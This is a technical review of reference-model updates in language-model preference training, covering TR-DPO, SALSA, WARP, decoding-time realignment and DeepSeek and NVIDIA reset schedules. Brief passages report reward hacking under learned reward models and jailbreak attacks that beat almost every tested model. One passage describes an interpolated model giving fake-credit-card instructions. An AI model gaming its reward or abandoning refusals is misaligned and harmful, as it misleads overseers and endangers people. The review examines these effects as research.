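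TR-IPO and TR-KTO apply the same reference updates to two relatives of DPO. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces the logarithmic loss with (m − m_ref − 1/(2β))², which is smallest when the policy's margin m exceeds the reference's margin m_ref by 1/(2β). If the policy reaches this target before the reference is reset to it, the reset raises the target by another 1/(2β). Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses individually labeled good or bad, and compares each response's log-ratio with an average over the policy's responses.

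### The curvature argument

Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to explain why DPO often makes preferred responses less likely. Part of the explanation comes from earlier work on DPO. The average of log(π/π_ref) over text sampled from the reference is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), so it must fall as the policy moves away from the reference. The supervised model used as the reference has usually been trained on the preferred responses, so they are typical of its output and their likelihood tends to fall too.

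The new part concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves. With s = −β(m − m_ref), it is

∇²L = E[σ(s) · ∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) · ∇s ∇sᵀ]

As the margin grows, s becomes more negative, σ(s) approaches zero and both terms vanish. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that if the probabilities of the training responses start falling early, the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Resetting the reference returns s to zero and restores the curvature. They confirm by measurement that larger values of μ and shorter intervals between resets keep σ(s) higher.

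I find nothing in the formula, however, that makes the recovery likelier than the decline.

 

The σ factor also multiplies the gradient, so a flat loss slows the decline as much as it slows any recovery. After a reset, the larger gradient raises m again, but it doesn't determine whether the preferred response gains probability or the rejected one loses it. The researchers acknowledge in the paper's appendix that part of IPO's curvature doesn't fade, yet IPO gained at least as much from a moving reference as DPO in most of the experiments. They derived no Hessian for KTO.

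A toy decision problem illustrates the effect of the moving reference in trust-region DPO. A tiny recurrent network chooses among nine possible paths through a tree. The network first learned three of the paths by imitation, then trained for 200 passes on a single preference between two of those three. Over 100 random seeds, DPO and IPO moved probability to the seven paths outside the pair. When the reference was softly updated with μ = 0.6 or reset every eight steps, those seven paths lost probability and the preferred path gained it. Ordinary KTO did not move probability to the seven paths, so the toy problem can't explain why a moving reference would help KTO.

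### Dialogue and summarization

The first full experiments used Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters. The tasks were dialogue, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and summarization of Reddit posts (TL;DR). On 500 test prompts, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of a model trained by the same method but with a fixed reference.

Values of μ from 0.5 to 0.6 and τ = 512 worked best in sweeps on the 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers then used μ = 0.6 and τ = 512 for all model sizes. The table gives wins minus losses on summarization, in percentage points.

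| Model and update | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B, soft | +4.6 | −2.2 | +4.0 |
| 2.8B, hard | +5.4 | +1.2 | +6.4 |
| 6.9B, soft | −7.8 | −9.0 | +6.8 |
| 6.9B, hard | +8.4 | +14.3 | +15.0 |
| 12B, soft | −1.2 | −9.0 | +0.2 |
| 12B, hard | −3.6 | +9.2 | +16.6 |

The paper's headline gains of 8.4, 14.3 and 15 points come from the hard update at 6.9 billion parameters. The soft update lost to the fixed reference in five of nine comparisons. On dialogue, the hard update's margins at 6.9 billion parameters ranged only from −2.0 to +2.2 points. With 500 prompts, each margin has a sampling error of about 4 points.

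The timing of the resets makes the headline gains hard to interpret. With the stated settings of one pass and a batch size of 128, training on the 73,396 summarization pairs takes about 573 steps. At τ = 512, the only reset comes 61 steps before the end, when the learning rate has fallen to about an eighth of its peak. Until then, the run follows the same algorithm as its baseline. The whole gain must therefore come from the last tenth of training or from ordinary variation between runs, which a significance test over prompts doesn't account for.

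One result from the dialogue sweep suggests that such variation, or some instability, can be large. In training runs of about 1,256 steps, TR-KTO with resets at steps 512 and 1,024 beat ordinary KTO by 40.4 percent to 33.6 percent. With a reset only at step 1,024, it lost by 11.8 percent to 79.0 percent.

### Quality at equal KL

Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β for the 2.8-billion-parameter dialogue model and plotted quality against KL from the original supervised model, to compare the methods at equal KL. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts from 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

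Models that stayed close to the supervised model scored about the same whether the reference was fixed or moving. Further from it, quality began to fall with a fixed reference but kept improving to a higher peak with a moving one. This held for DPO, IPO and KTO. In one comparison at equal distance from the supervised model (β = 0.03 for TR-DPO and 0.01 for DPO), TR-DPO kept more probability on both the preferred and the rejected training responses, so less had shifted to other text.

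This is the paper's best evidence because it rules out the simplest explanation, that a moving reference just weakens the penalty, although GPT-4 was the only judge. The result doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' proof, which concerns the training reward rather than GPT-4's scores.

At equal KL, models trained with TR-DPO also mostly produced shorter responses than those trained with DPO, so a preference for length is unlikely to explain their higher scores. The exception was the soft update at β = 0.01, where the model began repeating words. For every method, lowering β made responses less varied, as measured by how much they overlapped. At equal variety, the moving-reference versions again scored higher than DPO.

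### Llama 3 on general benchmarks

The second set of experiments used Llama 3 8B, with μ = 0.8 and τ = 32. In the "base" setting, the researchers fine-tuned the base model on conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" setting, they started from Meta's finished chat model and had it write the responses for the preference pairs. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, which has harder prompts. GPT-4 judges the responses in both benchmarks.

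| Method | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| TR-DPO, hard | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 17.8 | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| TR-IPO, soft | 29.5 | 19.4 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| TR-IPO, hard | 28.1 | 21.1 | 42.6 | 34.5 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 12.5 | 33.1 | 26.4 |
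| TR-KTO, soft | 14.7 | 14.9 | 37.9 | 29.2 |
| TR-KTO, hard | 16.5 | 14.3 | 41.3 | 30.9 |

The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are far larger than sampling error for most methods, while those on Arena-Hard are smaller. But the way the comparison was made favors the moving reference, because the baseline scores come from another group's paper, whose setup the researchers replicated, and the sweep over μ and τ used AlpacaEval itself. With μ = 0.1 or 0.2, TR-DPO scored slightly below ordinary DPO.

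The best reset interval, τ, also differed between tasks. One pass over UltraFeedback takes about 478 steps, so τ = 32 means 14 resets and τ = 512 would mean none. On the dialogue task, TR-DPO lost to DPO, 51.0 percent to 29.6 percent, when the reference was reset every 64 steps. A developer has to tune the interval for each dataset, and the run length in steps is a better starting point than a published τ.

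### Other abilities and jailbreaks

To check whether the extra drift weakened the Llama models' other abilities, the researchers tested them on MixEval, which combines questions from many existing tests. The starting models averaged 64.8 (base) and 74.7 (instruct). After training, all base models scored between 70.8 and 71.6 and all instruct models between 75.2 and 76.1, whether or not the reference had moved.

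Scores on individual subjects varied more. On the MATH questions, the instruct model scored 65.2 after DPO and 51.6 after TR-DPO with hard updates, but with IPO the hard updates raised the score from 48.4 to 57.4. Some of these subtests are tiny. All the scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are multiples of 25, which suggests that the subtest had as few as four questions. The averages make a broad loss of ability unlikely, but they can't rule out a loss in one subject.

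The researchers also attacked the base-setting models with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. One automated attack succeeded every time against every model, and the best single template from the other attack succeeded on 94 to 99 percent of questions. Moving the reference gave no real protection. The fixed-reference models already failed almost completely, so the test couldn't show whether a moving reference makes a safer model easier to break.

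### A soft update with almost no memory

With μ = 0.6 and an update after every step, 99 percent of the reference comes from the policy's last five steps. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by about two-thirds of a step when the next loss is computed. The margin m − m_ref then stays close to zero unless a single step changes m a lot.

In that case, the gradient on each pair simplifies to −(β/2) · ∇m for DPO and −(1/β) · ∇m for IPO. These point in the same direction, and the Adam optimizer removes most of the difference in scale. Both methods then raise the log-odds of preferred responses with a constant weight, and the main limits on how far the policy moves are the learning rate and the length of the run.

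The Llama results partly fit this account. In the instruct setting, DPO and IPO scored almost five points apart with a fixed reference (40.3 and 35.6) but nearly the same with a soft update (43.5 and 43.6). Training also became unstable at μ = 0.9 and at update intervals below 16 steps. However, at μ = 0.1 the reference trails the policy by only about nine steps, yet in the base setting this value scored ten points lower than μ = 0.8. Either the policy moves a long way in nine steps or something besides the lag contributes to the difference.

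*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents TR-DPO as the alternative to methods that drop the reference model to save memory. Under the soft update, older weights soon lose their influence on the reference, so TR-DPO may restrain the policy little more than those methods do, and it still needs the second model. It added a modest 3 to 7 percent to training time, but the reference's probabilities can't be computed in advance because the reference changes during training.

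### Synchronization settings in TRL

Many developers will encounter TR-DPO through TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, where it works differently. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, `sync_ref_model` is off by default, `ref_model_mixup_alpha` defaults to 0.6, and `ref_model_sync_steps` defaults to 512. When syncing is on, the code mixes the weights only when the step count is a multiple of `ref_model_sync_steps`.

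The defaults therefore combine the paper's two updates into one that its main experiments didn't test, a 60 percent mix every 512 steps. The starting model's share of the reference falls to 16 percent after two of these updates, or 1,024 steps. Under the paper's soft update, it falls to 16 percent after two steps and is negligible after ten. In a run of 478 steps, like the paper's Llama runs, the defaults would never change the reference.

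Setting the interval to 1 reproduces the soft update, while setting the share to 1 and the interval to τ reproduces the hard update. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also calls the combined rule TR-DPO. Another library, EasyDeL, defaults to a share of 0.9 every 64 steps. A result labeled "TR-DPO" is hard to interpret without both the share and the interval.

### Iterative DPO and merged references

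TR-DPO updates the reference but keeps the same stored preference pairs, while iterative DPO updates both. After each round, the current policy generates new responses, a judge or reward model ranks them, and the policy becomes the reference for the next round. Because the judge ranks current outputs, including any odd text that has become more likely, the next round can correct that text. If the judge ranks responses wrongly, training on those rankings carries the error into the next reference.

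Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested this with Llama 3.2 3B on Anthropic's helpfulness data. They ran three rounds at β = 0.1, ranked new responses with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and randomly flipped some of the labels. Instead of the latest policy, their method uses a weighted average of the policies from all rounds so far as the reference. It learns weights that make the merged model favor preferred responses, with a bonus for spreading the weight across several models.

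The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred each model's responses to the supervised model's, in percent. The first round is the same for both methods.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Iterative DPO, round 2 | Iterative DPO, round 3 | TPMM-DPO, round 2 | TPMM-DPO, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
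| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, iterative DPO improved in every round. With 10 or 30 percent of labels flipped, it peaked in the second round, and with 70 percent flipped, it got steadily worse. Fu and Xue attribute this to errors that accumulate through the reference. That explanation fits the 70 percent case well. At 10 percent, random flips should in the ideal case weaken the correct preference without reversing it, so overfitting to individual wrong labels may matter more.

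Merging helped even without label noise, so it does more than filter out bad labels. Learned weights also worked better than a plain average of the policies, scoring 68.4 against 63.7 in the third round at 10 percent noise. Without the bonus for spreading the weights, they collapsed onto a single policy and the score was 63.0.

The comparison matches the number of rounds but not the amount of drift. In the idealized account of resets, three rounds of iterative DPO multiply the exponent on the reward by 3. If each reference is instead a plain average of all earlier policies, including the supervised model, the factor is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8. The merged reference therefore keeps the policy closer to the start, and part of its advantage in the third round may come from having drifted less far past the peak. A plot of win rate against drift would settle this, as would a run of iterative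 DPO with a larger β. Fu and Xue discuss TR-DPO but don't include it in their comparison.

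## Weight-averaged references, from model soups to WARP

The merged reference in TPMM-DPO is an average of several policies' weights. Averaging weights can work well for models that descend from the same pretrained network, but it is usually useless for networks trained separately from scratch. Two other projects built their reference models by averaging. *SALSA* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2024) averages two supervised models and keeps the result fixed. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, uses a moving average of the policy as the reference and then also averages the weights from separate training runs.

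### Why averaging weights can work

A very small network shows how averaging weights can fail. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute y = x exactly, because x = relu(x) − relu(−x). One network may compute relu(x) in its first unit and −relu(−x) in its second, while another has them in the opposite order. In the first network, the input and output weights are both 1 for the first unit and both −1 for the second. In the other network, these values are swapped. Every weight therefore averages to 0, and the averaged network outputs 0 for every x.

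Fine-tuning changes the weights of a pretrained model too little to reorder its units, so two models fine-tuned from the same ancestor avoid this problem. Models on the straight line between them usually perform about as well as the two endpoints, and sometimes better. This property is known as linear mode connectivity. It is an empirical finding, but Ramé and colleagues give a partial explanation. If the weights θ stay close to those of the common ancestor, θ₀, the network's output f is roughly linear in them:

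f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + (θ − θ₀) · ∇f(x, θ₀)

Averaging the weights of two models then has almost the same effect as averaging their outputs, so errors that the models don't share partly cancel.

Measurements on Gemma 7B are consistent with this. After two separate reinforcement-learning runs from the same start, the two full sets of weights still pointed in almost exactly the same direction, because each run had changed them only slightly. The changes themselves were at nearly right angles to each other, which means the runs had moved the weights in mostly unrelated directions.

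### SALSA's averaged supervised models

SALSA changes only the reference model in ordinary PPO training. The developer fine-tunes the base model twice on the same example responses, with different random seeds. One of the resulting models becomes the starting policy, and the average of both models' weights becomes the reference. Chegini and colleagues call this average a model soup, after a 2022 paper by Wortsman and colleagues.

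The soup seems to be better than either of the models averaged to make it. Before any reinforcement learning, the average reward-model score for answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, rose as the weights moved from one supervised model toward the other, peaked halfway and then fell. With three supervised versions of Llama 2 7B, scores were highest when the three were weighted about equally.

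Chegini and colleagues then trained three models with each kind of fixed reference and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the responses. The table gives SALSA's percentage win rate against ordinary PPO, counting each tie as half a win.

| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.5 | 54.0 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.9 | 54.4 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 57.2 | 53.7 | 50.7 |

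All nine results favor SALSA, and five of the margins are more than twice their sampling error. But the PPO baseline had learned very little. Its win rate against the supervised model it started from was below 52 percent in eight of nine comparisons.

The baseline's stronger KL penalty may explain SALSA's advantage over PPO. PPO ran with an initial β of 0.2 and SALSA with 0.01, so the same KL divergence from the reference was penalized a twentieth as much in SALSA. The SALSA paper reports that β was tuned for each method, and that PPO at 0.01 ended up writing gibberish while SALSA did not. This is the paper's best evidence that the soup itself matters, but it is illustrated with a single response, and the paper gives no scores for values in between. The paper also doesn't plot reward against distance from the reference. Its win-rate tables omit the soup without reinforcement learning, so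 some of SALSA's advantage could be the soup's own quality, passed on to the policy through the penalty.

At high β, SALSA's responses shrank to nothing. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to an empty response having zero KL divergence from any reference. Under the exact formula the divergence isn't zero, because a normal reference model almost never ends a response immediately, and the penalty should include that choice. The collapse therefore probably has to do with how the training software counts tokens. Empty responses would avoid less penalty at the start of ordinary PPO, when the policy and reference are identical and the penalty is already zero, than in SALSA, where the policy starts at some distance from the soup.

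Two further experiments with Mistral help to show where the benefit comes from. Using only the second supervised model as the reference lowered the win rate against PPO on Arena-Hard to 43 percent, so differing from the starting model is not enough to make a reference helpful. Using separate penalties towards the two supervised models, each at half strength, did no better than PPO, with win rates of 48.4 and 47.2 percent on the two benchmarks.

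The second result is puzzling because two half-strength penalties amount to one full-strength penalty towards the geometric mixture of the two models. If the networks' logits were exactly linear in their weights, the soup would be that same mixture, token by token. The soup's advantage over the double penalty therefore comes either from the departure from linearity or from something else, such as the choice of β or chance. The double penalty's losses to PPO are also within sampling error.

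Larger soups did better in a small test with Llama 2, though each additional model requires another round of supervised fine-tuning. SALSA otherwise needs the same computing resources as PPO, since both use one frozen reference.

### The steps of WARP

A soup of supervised models is still a fixed reference, so it limits the policy's total movement in the usual way. WARP lets the reference move and relies on merging to control drift:

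1. Start M copies of the policy from the same model θ_init, which is the supervised model in the first iteration. Train each copy separately with REINFORCE, giving the prompts in a different order. The reference in each run is that run's own moving average, updated after every step at rate μ.
2. Compute how far each run has moved, δ_m = θ_m − θ_init, known as its task vector. Merge the runs by spherical interpolation (SLERP), one layer at a time. For two runs with an angle Ω between their task vectors, the merged model is

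θ_slerp = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

3. Move the merged model part of the way back: θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_slerp.
4. Use θ_η as the new θ_init and repeat.

The standard settings are M = 2, λ = 0.5, μ = 0.01, β = 0.1 and η = 0.3. After the last iteration, a developer can vary η between 0 and 1, now with the original supervised model as the other endpoint, to choose the balance between reward and drift.

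At λ = 0.5, spherical interpolation gives both task vectors the coefficient 1/(2 cos(Ω/2)), where Ω is the angle between them. This is their plain average stretched by a factor of 1/cos(Ω/2). When the task vectors are at right angles, as Ramé and colleagues measured, the plain average is only 71 percent as long as each task vector, and the stretch restores the full length.

If each task vector is the sum of a change that both runs made and a change specific to that run, a plain average keeps the shared change at full size and shrinks the run-specific part by 29 percent. Spherical merging enlarges the shared change by 41 percent and leaves the run-specific part at its original size. This would explain why, in the measurements, spherical merging raised the reward further at slightly higher drift, while plain averaging mainly reduced drift. The two methods therefore differ mostly in scale. If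 the task vectors are at right angles in every layer, moving back to η = 0.3 after a spherical merge gives the same model as moving back to η = 0.42 after a plain one. When the researchers extended the plain average beyond η = 1 to compare the full range, the two methods performed similarly at low drift, but spherical merging remained better at high drift.

From the second iteration on, no KL penalty uses the supervised model as its reference. Instead, step 3 limits drift from that model by discarding 70 percent of the merged change. The remaining 30 percent accumulates, and both reward and drift rose with each iteration.

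### The reference experiment on Gemma 7B

Before merging any models, Ramé and colleagues compared references in single runs. They trained Gemma 7B on conversation prompts using a large reward model, for up to 9,000 steps with 128 responses per batch. Every 100 steps they measured reward and drift from the supervised model, and they stopped any run whose drift reached 200 nats.

| Reference | β | Result |
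|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Reward rose quickly; drift reached 200 after about 1,000 steps |
| Supervised model | 0.01 | Reward leveled off near −0.46 |
| Supervised model | 0.1 | Reward leveled off near −0.62 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | Highest frontier overall; level with the fixed reference at β = 0.01 when drift was low |

With the same β of 0.1, only the fixed reference stopped the policy early. This follows from the theory of slow resets, since the moving average carries the penalty along with the policy. The more interesting result is that, at equal drift, the moving reference also had a higher reward than the run without a penalty.

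The description of this experiment gives the moving average's update rate, μ, as 0.1, while the method and setup sections give 0.01. The correct value is almost certainly 0.01, because the hyperparameter appendix states that every run with a moving average used μ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, chosen at the start of the project. The difference matters to anyone copying the method, because the reference trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 steps at 0.01 and only about 10 at 0.1.

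In the same appendix, halving μ to 0.005 and doubling β to 0.2 had similar effects. Each slightly improved the frontier and slowed training. The idealized formula for a moving average predicts this similarity, because its exponent on the reward after t steps is (1 + μt)/β, which in long runs depends mainly on the ratio μ/β.

The formula also implies that 9,000 steps at μ = 0.01 and β = 0.1 correspond to a fixed reference with β of about 0.001. Real training would fall short of that, but the researchers tried no fixed strength between 0.01 and 0. A fixed reference at 0.001 or 0.002 might have reached the same region of the plot. Without that run, the experiment shows only that a moving average beats a fixed reference at two strengths that were too strong for this budget and one that was too weak.

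Given Yang and colleagues' proof about fully optimized policies, any real advantage at equal drift must come from how training proceeds. Ramé and colleagues propose two mechanisms, gradual loosening of the penalty and distillation. In distillation, the average is a better model than the current policy, and the penalty pulls the policy towards it. They have some evidence for distillation. When they kept a moving average of the policy during the fixed-reference runs, without using it in training, the average's frontier was at least as good as the policy's. Noukhovitch and colleagues had seen the same in their work on Elastic Reset.

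All these rewards come from the same reward model used in training. Ramé and colleagues used the largest reward model available to them, so they had no stronger one to serve as a gold reward. They warn that their reward model is accurate only at low drift.

### What the merging added

Merging two runs, each trained for 9,000 steps, gave a higher reward than either run alone, and an equal mix did best. Moving the merged model back towards the supervised model then traced a frontier above both training runs. Merging more runs, up to five, raised the frontier further.

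Separate runs were important. Interpolating back from one run improved the reward much less, and averaging four checkpoints from the last 3,000 steps of that run didn't help. Checkpoints from one run share most of their errors, so averaging can't remove those errors. This also limits what a moving average can contribute within a run.

Even for a developer who wanted low drift, training a policy for longer and then pulling it back further gave a better tradeoff than training it briefly. Starting the second iteration at η = 0.3 was better than starting it at η = 0.5 below a drift of about 65 nats, and worse above it.

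Each of five iterations raised the frontier, but by less each time. To check whether the responses had really improved, Ramé and colleagues compared them with those of three Mistral models. A response scored 0.5 if it was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, with matching negative scores if it was worse.

| Model | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
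|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.0 | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 7B 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| One run, moving-average reference | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

A single run with the moving-average reference was no better than Gemma 1.1, the existing release. The gain over that release came from merging and repetition. The table has no row for a run with a fixed reference, so it doesn't show whether the better frontier in the reference experiment led to preferred responses.

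Preferences stalled after the third iteration while the reward frontier was still rising. This looks like early overoptimization, although the drop after the peak is too small to distinguish from noise. Length may have contributed, since responses grew longer as drift increased, and at equal drift, responses from the third iteration were longer than those from the first. Subtracting 0.0005 from the reward for each unit of length shortened them. Merging a run trained with this penalty and one trained without it improved the frontier, probably because the two runs differed more.

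They also tested the third iteration on standard benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompts.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP, programming | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval, programming | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |

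No score fell, and the 11-point gain on GSM8K is far beyond sampling error, but the comparison doesn't show that the reference model caused it. Gemma 1.1 is a separate release, so besides WARP's merging and repeated training, the two models may differ in their supervised starting point, prompts, reward model and training algorithm. The table also doesn't show whether WARP raised these abilities, preserved them or lost some of them, because there are no benchmark scores for the supervised model it started from. Scores for that model and for one run with each kind of reference would have answered most of these questions.

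### What WARP costs

Each iteration trains at least two policies. In the five-iteration experiment, each run lasted 9,000 steps in the first iteration, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. With two runs per iteration, the first three iterations took 46,000 steps in total, about five times as many as the single run in the table, and all five took 66,000. The runs within an iteration can be done in parallel on separate machines, which need to exchange weights only at the end. The moving average adds little overhead, since a fixed reference also needs a second network.

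Ramé and colleagues call the extra computation "a feature rather than a bug" because it lets developers use more computing power to get a better model. Their argument would be stronger with a baseline that used the same 46,000 steps more simply, such as one long run with a smaller μ.

### Interpolation as a substitute for choosing β

WARP's third step, interpolation, is useful even without the others. Developers normally have to choose β before training and start again if the policy drifts too far. With interpolation, they can train one policy with a weak penalty and decide afterwards how much of the change to keep.

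The proof behind decoding-time realignment shows that this idea is exact for probabilities. A model that keeps a share η of an optimal policy's change in log-probabilities is optimal for a penalty of β/η. Keeping 30 percent of the change from a run at β = 0.1 is then equivalent to training at β = 0.33. Suppose training raised the log-odds of a better answer from 0 to 6, and so its probability from 0.5 to 0.998. At η = 0.3, the log-odds are 1.8 and the probability is 0.86. The policy keeps 72 percent of its gain in probability but only 42 percent of its drift from the reference.

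An ideal run with a stronger penalty would reach the same point, so this doesn't explain why WARP's interpolated models had a better frontier than the training runs. Side effects of training could explain it. For example, if training also pushed the log-odds between two equally good phrasings from 0 to 2, that change alone would add 0.33 nats of KL. Interpolating at η = 0.3 would reduce this to 0.04 nats, because KL grows roughly with the square of a small change. A run that stopped early might already have the full side effect.

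Ramé and colleagues also prove, under two assumptions, that interpolated models lie above the straight line between the starting model and the trained one on a reward–KL plot. The assumptions are that output probabilities change linearly with the weights, and that an interpolated model's reward is at least the interpolation of the two models' rewards. The first is hard to believe at drifts of tens of nats, but the measured curves had the required shape, with drift almost linear in η and reward rising fastest at first.

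Decoding-time realignment itself mixes the two models' outputs instead of their weights. It draws each token from

softmax(λ · h_trained + (1 − λ) · h_start)

where h stands for a model's logits and λ plays the role of η. The method needs no further training, and a developer can set λ separately for each user or task. However, it doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Mixing the weights avoids that cost at some loss of performance, so Liu and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to find a good value by mixing outputs and then retrain once with the corresponding β.

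They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained one T5-Large model at β = 0.1, then varied λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01. A PaLM 2 model judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. Results from the mixtures suggested that a penalty of 0.1 was too strong, and models retrained with weaker penalties confirmed this. In a simpler test that rewarded summaries of 40 to 50 tokens, mixtures and retrained models had similar length distributions.

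Interpolation scales back good and bad changes alike. A flaw that training reinforced as strongly as the better answer in the example also remains at 86 percent, while useful behavior that was initially rare mostly disappears. If training raised the probability of a correct solution from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, the probability at η = 0.3 is only 6 percent. In WARP's chat training, the reward fell slowly as η decreased, so it seems not to have depended on such rare responses, but training on hard reasoning problems might.

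Moving back toward the starting model also restores its faults. Liu and colleagues asked a 7-billion-parameter chat model how to make a fake credit card. The fully trained version refused and warned of the legal consequences. At λ = 1/6, the model said it did not condone crime but offered a general overview, and at λ = 0 it gave instructions. A developer who interpolates to recover lost abilities therefore has to retest refusals at the chosen λ.

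## Reference resets in long reasoning runs

WARP updates its reference after every training step, but developers of reasoning models more often keep the reference fixed for hundreds of steps and then replace it with a copy of the current policy. Their runs can last thousands of steps on problems with checkable answers, so the policy has time to move far from any fixed reference.

### DeepSeek's replacement schedule

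The practice goes back to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO. In each round of the paper's iterative version of GRPO, the policy generates responses, the developers use them to train the reward model further (with 10 percent older data mixed in), and the current policy becomes the reference for the next round. The main purpose was to update the reward model, which may no longer score responses well once the policy has changed. Because each reset came with an updated reward model, a flaw in the first one did not have to accumulate over every later round. The KL penalty was fairly strong, at β = 0.04.

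With R1-Zero, DeepSeek began replacing the reference on a fixed schedule. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training this model directly from a base model, using GRPO, β = 0.001 and a rule-based reward for the answer and its format. Training took 10,400 steps, and the latest policy became the reference every 400 steps. DeepSeek generated new responses every 16 steps, so each reference served for 25 batches of responses. If all 26 rounds had reached their optimum, the result would have been the same as with a fixed reference and a β of about 0.00004. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

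The developers fine-tuned the main R1 model on a few thousand example responses before starting reinforcement learning. In the first reinforcement-learning stage, they again replaced the reference every 400 steps. They explain that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that replacing the reference balances exploration and stability. They don't support this with a comparison against a fixed reference.

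They also point out that PPO's KL penalty adds up over a response, so the policy can reduce it by writing shorter responses, which discourages long reasoning. GRPO avoids this problem by putting the penalty in the loss instead, normally in the token-level form.

DeepSeek was more cautious with learned rewards. R1's second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, but the developers used reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness only in the last 400 because they had found that longer training on such rewards can lead to reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) attributes the late start to the need for solid reasoning skills first. Either way, DeepSeek limited the damage from learned rewards by using them for less time, since a reference that follows the policy cannot limit total drift.

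### NVIDIA's eight runs

NVIDIA made resets a central part of its 2025 work on prolonged reinforcement learning, or ProRL. The follow-up report, *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had learned to reason through supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The researchers trained it on 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science questions, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 instruction-following prompts. Programs graded all the responses. They marked mathematics and science answers right or wrong and scored code by the share of tests it passed. Responses to the puzzles and instructions could also earn partial credit.

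The algorithm was GRPO with a very weak penalty, β = 0.0001. For most of training, the model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Following DAPO, the researchers raised the upper clipping limit, which gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely, and skipped prompts that the model always or never solved.

The paper describes the training as stable over hundreds of thousands of steps, which is hard to reconcile with its compute budget. The project used about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or roughly 500 hours of running time. Each batch of 256 prompts produced 4,096 responses and four gradient updates. Even if every gradient update counts as a step, 200,000 steps would leave only 36 seconds per batch to generate the responses, grade them and update the model. A total in the thousands is more plausible.

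The researchers observed that, as training continues, the KL term can come to dominate the loss and make the policy's updates smaller. To counter this, they used hard resets, replacing the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarting the optimizer. They monitored validation scores, KL divergence, entropy and response length, and reset when scores fell or stopped improving rather than at fixed intervals.

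| Run | Hard resets mentioned | Other changes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Training on all tasks except instruction following | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | One, at the start | None | Scores rose again while response length stayed stable |
| 3 | None | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated answers without stopping |
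| 4 and 5 | None | Reward reduced for responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains leveled off |
| 6 and 7 | Two | 32 responses per prompt | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | None | 16,000-token limit, back to 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

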